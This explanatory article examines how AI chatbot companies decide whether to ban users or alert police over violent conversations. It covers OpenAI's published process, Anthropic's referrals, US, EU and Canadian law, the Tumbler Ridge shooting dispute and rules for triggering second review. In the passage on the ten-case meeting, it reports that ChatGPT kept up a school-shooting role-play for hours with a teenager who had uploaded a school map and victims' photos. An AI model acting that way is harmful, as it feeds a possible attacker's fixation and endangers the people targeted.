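# Independent second review of escalation decisions in AI content moderation

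## How an AI company handles a conversation that suggests violence

Independent second review of escalation decisions is a proposed safeguard for companies that run AI chatbots. When staff find a user who may be planning violence, they must decide whether to leave the account alone, watch it, ban it or tell the police. Under the proposal, a separate team reviews the case if the people who handled it disagreed or had doubts, whether or not anyone has been harmed. No AI company is publicly known to have a team that follows this rule, so most of the evidence on whether it would help comes from other fields.

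Escalation decisions come at the end of a process that starts with software. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the fullest public description of one such process, *Our commitment to community safety*, on 28 April 2026. Escalation means passing a case beyond the first reviewer, to specialists or senior staff inside the company or to someone outside it. A referral is an escalation in which the company, on its own initiative, gives the police information about a user. Containment means limiting what the user can do on the service through a ban, suspension, restriction or block on new accounts.

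### OpenAI's steps

In a hypothetical case, a user complains to ChatGPT over two weeks about the manager who fired him. One evening he asks when office car parks usually empty, and a few days later he asks which rifles he could buy without a long wait. Either question on its own could come from someone harmless.

Software screens the messages first. The tools OpenAI lists include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat"), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Hash-matching would not help here because the man is typing new sentences. A classifier might or might not flag the rifle question. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks only become clear as a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations, and it says ChatGPT has become better at recognising such patterns. But that claim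 is about how the chatbot responds to the user, and OpenAI does not say whether its monitoring software has improved in the same way. If no system flags the conversation, no human reads it, and there is no decision for a second reviewer to check.

If a system does flag it, trained personnel read the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of earlier behaviour. This first human assessment is the first-tier review. OpenAI limits the reviewers' access to user information for privacy reasons, and nothing in its description suggests that they look beyond the service, for example to find out whether the man owns a gun. They can dismiss the case or give it low priority. They can also conclude that he has broken OpenAI's rules, that he may carry out an act of violence, or that the case needs more detailed human review.

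If the user has committed what OpenAI calls a bannable offence, the company aims to cut off their access immediately. It may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

A limited subset of cases goes on to a deeper investigation, and each must show signs of potentially serious real-world harm. Investigators then assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", presumably a fixed set of factors. OpenAI does not list them.

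The last step is notifying the police, which OpenAI says it does when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The invented user might not meet a strict reading of either word, because he has named no day and made no threat. OpenAI seems to have had this sort of user in mind. It says its referral criteria are flexible because there may be a risk of imminent violence even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

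OpenAI had described a simpler process the year before. In September 2025 Mint reported that the company sent threats against other people to a specialised pipeline, where trained moderators could ban the account and, if they found an imminent threat, might alert the authorities. Users who expressed suicidal thoughts were given a crisis line number, and OpenAI did not refer those cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. The deeper investigation and flexible criteria in the April 2026 text do not appear in Mint's summary, so OpenAI may have added them later.

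### Banning a user without telling anyone

An AI company bans a user for breaking its rules, but reports the user only if people outside the service are in danger. OpenAI writes that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user.

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI banned accounts linked to users who sought information about biological weapons and poisons but did not notify law enforcement in those cases. The *Journal* cited people familiar with the matter, not a company document. OpenAI replied that it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok received similar requests, and the companies largely handled them through internal reviews,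 account restrictions and other safety controls.

OpenAI may well have followed its own standard here. People who ask how to grow a pathogen seldom mention a date or a victim. They could be students or novelists, or could be years away from being able to use the answer. "Imminent" is a poor description of a threat that develops slowly. But when the company bans someone without a referral, it can no longer see what they write next, nobody else knows to look, and the person can open an account with a competitor. The public cannot tell whether any of the banned users was dangerous.

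### Missed threats and mistaken referrals

A company can fail to refer a dangerous case (a missed threat) or refer a harmless one (a mistaken referral). After a mistaken referral, police may visit someone who was joking, writing fiction or venting.

A hypothetical example shows how reducing mistaken referrals can increase missed threats. Suppose 1,000 cases reach the deeper investigation and 10 of those users are dangerous. With a loose threshold, investigators refer 9 of the 10 dangerous users and 10 percent of the 990 harmless ones, so they miss 1 threat and make 99 mistaken referrals. With a strict threshold, they refer 5 of the dangerous users and 1 percent of the harmless ones, which cuts mistaken referrals to about 10 but raises missed threats to 5. Even then, about two in three referrals are mistaken because harmless users far outnumber dangerous ones.

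Where the threshold should sit depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a user is dangerous, *M* the cost of a missed threat and *R* the cost of a mistaken referral. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*, and referring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, if one assumes for simplicity that a referral always prevents the attack. Referring is then the better choice whenever

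*p* > *R* / (*M* + *R*).

If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a mistaken referral, the company should refer a conversation when the probability of a real threat is at least 1 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

Nobody can put real values into this formula, but it shows two reasons why colleagues might disagree about the same man. They may differ over how likely he is to act, or they may agree on that but differ over how much harm a needless police visit does. The threshold "imminent and credible" sounds fairly high. Lowering it would catch more dangerous users but also lead to more mistaken referrals. To reduce both missed threats and mistaken referrals, a company needs better information or better judgment about each case, which advocates of a second review hope it will provide.

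### What other companies publish

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published less than OpenAI about the steps it takes, and its referrals have drawn much press coverage. Its privacy policy, effective 10 September 2026, allows disclosure to law enforcement if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. The same article notes a narrower test in Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025, which requires a danger of death or serious physical injury for emergency disclosures. *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, quotes another narrow version, which covers emergencies that could lead to imminent physical harm or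 death.

The most likely explanation is that the narrow wordings apply when the authorities ask Anthropic for data, while the broad one also covers data it volunteers. If so, Anthropic's policy lets it volunteer data in more cases than OpenAI's does. For example, a threat to burn down an empty building could qualify under a rule about property but would be hard to fit under one about harm to other people.

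The best-documented case began on 26 September 2026, when a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. A message the next day mentioned a new gun. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the arrest report, Anthropic monitors chats for threatening phrases and content and passes the more severe ones to human reviewers, and the review team decided to report its findings. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes a single reviewer who judged the threat credible and reported it. The difference may only be a journalist's loose wording, but it matters for second review, which would have no disagreement to start from if only one person reviewed the chat. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and she faces a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a sort of diary, and RMF24 reports that she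 denied any real intention to attack.

In August, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a user who wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The user told the *San Francisco Standard* that he was not serious, and police neither arrested nor charged him. Anthropic refused to show the officers the messages, citing its internal policy, according to *The American Prospect*, which drew on the *Standard*'s reporting. The police therefore had to rely on the company's account of a threat against its own chief executive. The referral was also not especially fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentary that relays the *Standard*'s reporting, writes that the user sent the message on a Friday afternoon and that police were called at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday.

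Neither case shows whether Anthropic made an error, or which kind. Police may decline to charge a man who was dangerous, and a woman who faces a felony charge may only have been writing as she would in a diary. Outsiders often won't be able to tell, because a police visit that prevents an attack can look just like a visit over a bad joke.

Anthropic also has a "person-of-interest process" for tracking concerning behaviour over time and catching escalation early, according to a statement it gave the *Wall Street Journal* in July, quoted in The American Prospect. Its security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that reached the police. The company can therefore monitor someone instead of dismissing the concern or referring it to the police, though it is unclear from the statement how it decides when to start or stop tracking a person.

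Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have general clauses but do not appear to have published a comparable sequence of steps. In 2025, Google's policy allowed it to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believed that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and included school shootings among its examples. Microsoft's privacy statement at the time allowed disclosure to help prevent loss of life or serious injury. Meta said in its rules on violent content that it works with law enforcement where it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. xAI's privacy policy contained a broader clause about protecting health and safety. These clauses describe what the company may do, but not who decides or how sure that person has to be.

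People who review conversations may not be checking them for safety, either. Google has told Gemini users that human reviewers read some of their chats, and Meta has reserved the right to review conversations with its AI manually. Business Today reports that contractors could see the prompts and photos that users submitted to the image editor in Microsoft's Copilot. Some of this material was disturbing or potentially illegal, but the contractors' job was to judge whether the AI's output was accurate, not to flag users.

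### When the law requires a report

In the United States, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report such a conversation to the authorities. IBTimes UK notes that US law does not require them to report most user requests about biological weapons, poisons and similar dangers. Federal law does require online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of those reports but no figure for referrals over violence. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 allows a provider to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, but does not require it to. How well a law that old fits chatbots is debatable.

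Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting provider to promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because a suspicion is enough and the crime need not be imminent. However, the Act imposes no general obligation to monitor users, so the duty begins only once the provider becomes aware of such information.

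It is unclear whether Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to chatbots, which the Act does not name. The article covers hosting services, which the Act defines as those that store information provided by users at their request. That plainly describes a social network or a file-sharing site. A chatbot company also stores what its users type, often in a history they can reopen, which is a decent argument for counting it as a host. But the storage is arguably incidental to the service's main purpose, generating answers. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers some of its services, but that does not establish that Article 18 covers private chats. If it does, a company that reports only when a risk is imminent is probably reporting too late under EU law.

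Canada has gone furthest towards rules specifically for chatbots, though they are not yet law. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June 2026. It would cover chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user, if they have enough users or the government designates them. Canadian Heritage promised in the accompanying press release, *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026), that chatbot companies would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crises, such as when a user intends to harm someone.

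The bill would not itself require chatbot operators to report threats of violence to the police. Under section 17, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police of content that points to a risk of death or serious bodily harm to another person, but these guidelines are not part of a chatbot operator's "duty to act responsibly". Section 51 would require the operator to interrupt the chat when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct that user to a crisis service staffed by humans. Section 52 would also bind operators to any further measures the regulations prescribe for such situations, which, on its wording, could include a call to the police. Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires operators to search for harmful content.

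A chatbot operator would file a digital safety plan with the Commission. The plan would describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police, and would give the number of notifications and the circumstances of each. An operator with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The published plan must omit the circumstances of individual notifications, and the operator may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information.

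All of this may change. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Commons heritage committee was still hearing witnesses, with the remaining House stages and the Senate still to come. By 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to them. The blog is sceptical because ministers always say so, and the governing Liberals have the majority to vote down any they dislike. The amendments it discusses concern age limits, safety by design and the definition of hate speech, not police referral.

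### Who makes the decision

In its April description, OpenAI explains in detail what happens to a flagged conversation but says very little about the people who handle it. The company does not say who conducts the deeper investigation. It could be a separate team of specialists or the first-tier reviewers with more time and data. OpenAI also does not identify the executive the investigators report to, which matters because a head of safety, a general counsel and a head of product would each have different reasons to worry about a call to the police.

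OpenAI does not explain what happens if a behavioural expert finds the invented user's threat credible and the investigator doesn't. It doesn't say whose view prevails, whether one person can make or block a referral alone, or whether anyone records the objection. It does review appeals, but those come from users who want their accounts back, and a potential victim who doesn't know about the case cannot appeal. Anthropic's published clauses don't explain these points either.

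The companies may have sensible internal rules and prefer to keep them private, perhaps so that dangerous users cannot learn to stay just below the threshold. But outsiders cannot check such rules, so they cannot tell a good process from a bad one until a case goes wrong. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI decided that the shooter's account did not meet its threshold for referral. Readers of the April description still cannot tell who at the company would make that decision today, or who could overturn it.

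## OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. The company considered telling the police at the time but decided against it, reportedly after some of its staff had urged a referral. A second review is meant for disputes like this one, so the case is an obvious test of the idea.

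OpenAI has confirmed the outline of these events. Almost everything known about the argument inside the company comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. People suing OpenAI have made further allegations, which no court has tested.

### The flag, the debate and the ban

OpenAI set out its version of events in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her for breaking the rules, but it did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI said it flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's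 *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first reported the disagreement. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought her messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders declined. The newspaper cites people familiar with the matter and does not report how many employees wanted a referral or what the others argued.

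In a later *Fortune* article, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that the dozen employees themselves decided not to alert the authorities, which would mean they reached a consensus rather than being overruled. But his article relies on the Journal's reporting, in which the leaders decided, so the Journal is the better source.

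OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral. O'Leary does not mention any disagreement, and a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal only that the activity did not meet the company's criteria, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The evidence that staff disagreed with the decision therefore still comes from unnamed sources. Their account is probably right, since OpenAI has publicly disputed other claims about the decision but not this one.

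The reviewers also apparently lacked important information that local police already had. Police had gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, as The Wall Street Journal also reported. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew this in June 2025, and the police did not know about the conversations.

### From the ban to the apology

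OpenAI has confirmed that Van Rootselaar went on using ChatGPT through a second account. O'Leary writes that the company had a system for detecting banned users who return, but discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then shared the account with the police. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI tells people whose accounts it has shut down how to resume using the service, including how to get around a 30-day suspension, according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026).

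OpenAI's lawyers have since said that she averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The first period runs well past the June ban, so the count presumably includes the second account. At these rates, she sent only about 300 messages in the last three months before the attack, which would have left the company's software much less to detect. The provincial government and the school district put the full history at more than 29,000 messages. The two sides may be counting differently, for instance with and without the chatbot's replies.

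On 10 February, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting.

Canadian ministers met senior OpenAI staff two weeks later. Solomon said afterwards the company had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Within two days, OpenAI promised in O'Leary's letter a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

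In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter of apology in a local newspaper, *Tumbler RidgeLines*. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. A company spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The apology is weak evidence about what went wrong, because Altman could regret the outcome without believing that anyone had misapplied the company's rules.

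### The changed criteria

In the February letter, O'Leary writes that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria. The resulting standard, which OpenAI described again in April, is flexible and does not require a user to have discussed a target, means or timing. She writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

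The words "imminent and credible" survived this revision. What changed is the evidence that OpenAI expects to find before it applies them. In June the company had looked for imminent planning, and planning usually leaves traces such as a place or a date. The newer criteria ask about risk, which reviewers can infer from other things, such as a fixation on past attacks or a recent crisis. (Those two examples are illustrations. OpenAI has not published its list.)

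The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account warrants caution. O'Leary made it sixteen days after the attack, to a government that was threatening to act if the company didn't. Warnings in old messages are also much easier to see once their author has killed people. Outsiders cannot check the claim because they have neither the criteria nor an official copy of the messages. Still, the change O'Leary describes would plausibly matter for a user who talked about gun violence for days but never named her school.

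If OpenAI revised the criteria several months before 26 February, it probably did so before the shooting. It may then have had a closed case that met the revised criteria for referral for some weeks or months. O'Leary does not mention anyone reviewing closed cases again when the criteria changed, though OpenAI has since promised to re-review old ones.

### The dispute over who decided

The plaintiffs' account of the decision has become more specific over time. The mother of an injured girl filed the first suit on 9 March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. She alleged that moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm and that OpenAI's leadership declined to alert the police, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In April, seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco. They also alleged that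 a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities and that leaders chose only to deactivate the account.

On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints, which named Chris Lehane, the head of OpenAI's global affairs team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, an NPR report (Bond, 2026), describes the new allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. Lehane's team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, then allegedly overruled the investigators.

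In one of the complaints, the teacher Deidre Rushlow alleges that the decision was made by "Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. She makes the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. Her lawyers evidently could not say who made the decision. Lehane is not a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. He also denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. Kwon said that the investigations team and the legal department both report to him, and that together they define the referral standards and apply them to difficult cases.

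Kwon's denial is firm but fairly narrow. In the statements Bond quotes, he does not deny that investigators recommended a referral or that someone more senior rejected it, and he does not name who made the decision. He does describe whom the investigators answer to, which OpenAI's April account of its process left out. If investigators and lawyers disagree, Kwon would be the natural person to settle the matter, with Altman above him. This is an inference from the reporting lines as he described them in September 2026, and it does not establish what happened in June 2025.

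British Columbia sued on 21 September and made a similar claim, that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. The province's complaint doesn't independently confirm this claim, because it cites the same whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post that relays the *Guardian*'s reporting.

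The complaints also differ in how they describe the risk, a point press coverage tends to pass over. The March plaintiffs alleged that moderators saw an *imminent* risk, while the later complaints alleged a *credible* one. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that by November the plaintiffs claimed two employees who reviewed the account had seen a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. If the two employees found the threat credible but said nothing about when it might be carried out, their superiors could have fully accepted that finding and still concluded that the case fell short of the threshold.

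### The meeting about ten cases

Around the same time, OpenAI staff were arguing about the threshold for referrals. Mint, summarising a later Journal report that also relied on people familiar with the matter, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about ten cases to settle the criteria. The company was then notifying the authorities roughly 15 to 30 times a year, and the investigators wanted it to do so far more often. The lawyers wanted more privacy for users, a view Altman had reportedly also expressed inside the company. OpenAI said it was concerned about the distress that an unexpected police visit can cause a young person and their family.

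One of the cases under discussion was that of a Tennessee high-school student whose conversations with ChatGPT looked like preparation for a shooting at a school. OpenAI had already reported that student to the authorities.

Employees also debated the case of a teenager in Texas, and leaders decided against a referral. After school, he would ask ChatGPT to role-play a scenario in which he shot his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of his school, photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing, and pictures of himself with a gun. The chatbot reportedly continued the role-play for hours.

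Somebody at OpenAI presumably classed the Tennessee conversations as planning and the Texas ones as fantasy. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but the Texas teenager had specified a weapon, a place and a set of victims, which many people would consider preparation whatever he called it. By OpenAI's account, Van Rootselaar never mentioned her school. The Texas teenager has not committed any violence that the company's employees know of. That does not show that the leaders were right about him, since a dangerous person may never act, or may act later. But a company that re-examines decisions only after someone is hurt would have had no reason to look at his case again.

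Mint does not date the meeting more precisely, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the decision on Van Rootselaar's account. Either way, if the report is accurate, the investigators' disagreement with the lawyers extended well beyond this one user, because they thought the company was referring too few people in general.

### The lawsuits and the sealed records

By November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting in the federal court for the Northern District of California, all before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley. British Columbia and the local school district, which sued together, accuse them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. They want damages that would help pay for a new school. They also want a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, so a judge could in theory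 prescribe parts of the referral process.

The province also argues that OpenAI was free to alert police. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the privacy policy in force for Canadian users in June 2025 let the company decide whether to share personal data with government authorities to protect the public.

OpenAI first tried to have the existing cases sent to British Columbia. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises its 2 September motion, which argued that the victims, police, mental health providers and school officials are there, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena. The individual plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who took part in reviewing the account was in California. Both sides may well be right, since most of the evidence about the shooter is in Canada and most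 of the evidence about OpenAI's decision is in the United States. A Canadian court would also probably award much less in damages.

On 18 November OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. Its lawyers argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that product liability does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. They also deny that OpenAI had any duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and had argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replies that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist.

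If Corley accepts that there was no duty to warn, the claims about the referral could fail without any finding on who made the decision or why. If she rejects the motion, the plaintiffs can press for emails and testimony from the people involved.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also been trying to get records from OpenAI. In February, the office asked for information about the company's policies and practices and about its applications' interactions with the shooter. It opened an investigation in June after OpenAI did not comply, and issued an order in September. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation is about the use of personal information and whether the chatbot's replies could influence behaviour, so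 even if OpenAI loses, the documents may reveal more about ChatGPT than about the staff who reviewed the account.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of practical advice on making explosives or other weapons. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that press coverage had already made much of the material public and that neither the RCMP nor the provincial government had asked her to seal it. The province opposed the sealing.

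Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts how providers disclose users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the Act does not apply. But if other judges take the same view, AI companies will find it harder to cite the Act as a reason for not reporting a dangerous user.

Corley set 8 December as the date to put the complaints on the public docket with only those redactions, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to move the cases and a separate request by Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, to open records.

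As of 5 December, press coverage of the litigation had revealed no email, meeting note or written recommendation from June 2025. The chat logs contain only what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other, not what OpenAI's employees said about it. But if the June messages become public, threat assessment specialists outside the company could read much of what the reviewers read and form their own view, though they would know that a shooting followed.

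### Whether a second review would have changed the decision

A deliberation trigger is a rule that starts a second review because of something in the decision process, such as disagreement or an overruled recommendation. If the reporting is right, OpenAI's handling of the account in June 2025 would easily have met such a trigger, because about a dozen people debated the account and leaders turned down a recommendation that some of them had made. With this rule and a separate second team in place, a second review could have started before the shooting.

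The second team's decision would have depended on why the first one went wrong. The reviewers or their superiors may have misread the messages, or they may have read them correctly but applied a rule that set too high a threshold for alerting police.

Suppose OpenAI refers a user to police when the chance of an attack is at least 10 percent, and the first reviewers estimate 4 percent. If the messages justified an estimate of 15 percent, the reviewers misjudged them, and a fresh team has a decent chance of catching the error. But if 4 percent was a fair estimate, a competent second team will arrive at about the same number and also decide against a referral, so only a lower threshold would change the result.

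OpenAI's threshold required the danger to be imminent as well as sufficiently probable. The attack came about eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who knew in June that Van Rootselaar would attack her old school the following February would have struggled to call that imminent. A second team could therefore have judged the facts correctly, applied the rule as written, and still agreed with the first. This is the strongest argument that the threshold itself was wrong, though it relies on hindsight. Nobody knows what she intended in June, and the reviewers may have had good grounds to fear something sooner.

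Other evidence also suggests that the problem was the rule for referring cases. OpenAI says it changed its mind because it revised the criteria, not because somebody had misread the account. At the ten-case meeting, the investigators reportedly wanted more referrals in general, which is a complaint about the rule. The families' lawyers also allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that is true, the company was worried about how many other cases a lower threshold would require it to report.

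Evidence of an error of judgment is harder to find, but there is some. The employees who urged a referral presumably knew the criteria and may have believed that the account met them. The March plaintiffs allege that they did, saying that moderators saw an imminent risk. OpenAI has also described its June 2025 test as one of credible and imminent *risk*, but says it did not find credible and imminent *planning*. A person can be dangerous without having a plan. If the decision-makers treated the absence of a plan as the absence of a risk, they misapplied their own test, and a second team might have noticed.

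On balance, the threshold looks like the bigger problem. A second team bound by the June 2025 criteria might well have upheld the decision. The team would have been more useful if it could also have told the company that the criteria were producing bad results.

The September plaintiffs instead allege that trained investigators judged the case correctly and executives overruled them to protect the company's reputation. Kwon denies this, and there is little evidence for it. If it were true, a second team would have helped only if the same executives could not overrule it too. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. A second team paid by OpenAI would not fully address that objection.

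The police would also have had to stop the attack after receiving a referral. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes British Columbia's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The province may be right, since officers who had already taken guns out of the home might have treated a report of violent conversations very seriously. But they already knew a good deal about her, and a warning might have lost its urgency over eight months. The public record does not yet support estimates of these chances, so the following percentages are invented. If a second team had a 50 percent chance of reversing the decision, and the police had a 40 percent chance of preventing the attack once they knew, the second review would have had a 20 percent chance of saving those eight people.

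## What sets off a second review

An AI company cannot have a second team re-examine every flagged conversation, so it needs a rule for picking cases. It could pick them based on what happened after the first decision, the user or messages involved, or whether the people who made the decision disagreed or had doubts. It could also pick them at random. The choice matters because the second team can only correct mistakes in the cases it receives.

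### Waiting for something to happen

An outcome trigger starts a review because of what followed the decision, such as an attack, an appeal, a lawsuit or press coverage. It works fairly well for wrongful bans, because banned users know about the ban and have a strong reason to complain. It can also reveal mistaken referrals when the person the police visited learns who made the referral. But it finds a missed threat only after the user has hurt someone, and only if somebody connects the attacker with the account.

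Researchers call the underlying difficulty the selective-labels problem. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have. An AI company has the same problem with the users it doesn't refer. In the earlier example with the strict threshold, investigators referred about 15 of 1,000 users, 5 of them dangerous. The police may tell the company something about those 15. The other 985 include 5 more dangerous users, and the company has no routine way to identify them.

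This skews what staff learn from experience. They may hear about ten needless police visits but not about the five people they missed, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that they are referring too many users.

### Choosing cases by content or at random

A company could instead review every case with certain features, such as a user under 18, a named school or an attempt to buy a gun. Meta's cross-check, for example, gives extra review to posts by prominent users. This kind of trigger can catch errors that all the first reviewers agreed on, and it works before anyone gets hurt. But someone has to choose the features in advance. A rule about named schools would have missed Van Rootselaar, who never mentioned hers, according to OpenAI. A rule about gun violence would have covered her case, but it would also have sent chats from many people writing thrillers to second review.

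Random sampling needs no list, and every closed case has some chance of being picked. It is good at finding common faults, such as reviewers reading the flagged message and skipping the conversation around it, but bad at finding rare ones. If the company audits 5 percent of the 985 unreferred cases, it re-reads about 49 of them, and there is roughly a 77 percent chance that none of the 5 dangerous users is among them. Even when such a user comes up, the auditors only form another opinion about him and don't learn what he will do.

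A deliberation trigger relies on the first reviewers' own sense of how hard the case was, which the company already has. It takes less work than reviewing whole categories of users, and it can prompt a second review before any harm occurs. Staff can object to a referral as well as to the lack of one. But the trigger works only if somebody doubts the decision and records that doubt.

### Turning deliberation into rules

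"Internal deliberation" is too vague to trigger a second review, because it covers even a casual conversation between two colleagues about a case. A company needs triggers that its case-management software can detect. The following procedure uses four: a split verdict, low stated confidence, a recorded dissent, and a specialist overruled by another department. The numbers in it are placeholders.

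1. Two reviewers separately read every case that reaches the deeper investigation. Before they talk to each other, each records whether to refer the user to the police, and how confident they are in that answer on a scale from 50 to 100 percent.
2. The case goes to the second team if the two answers differ.
3. It also goes there if either reviewer is less than 70 percent confident.
4. It also goes there if anyone who worked on the case records an objection. One sentence is enough.
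5. It also goes there if an executive or another department overrules a specialist's recommendation, whether the specialist wanted a referral or opposed one.
6. The software opens the second review, and nobody who took part in the first decision can cancel it.
7. If anyone involved thinks an attack could come within days, the second team starts at once.

In the invented case of the user who had lost his job and asked about office car parks and rifles, one reviewer votes against a referral with 85 percent confidence because the man has threatened nobody. The other also votes against it, but with only 60 percent confidence because the two questions came so close together. Although the reviewers agree, the case goes on for further review because the second reviewer's confidence is low.

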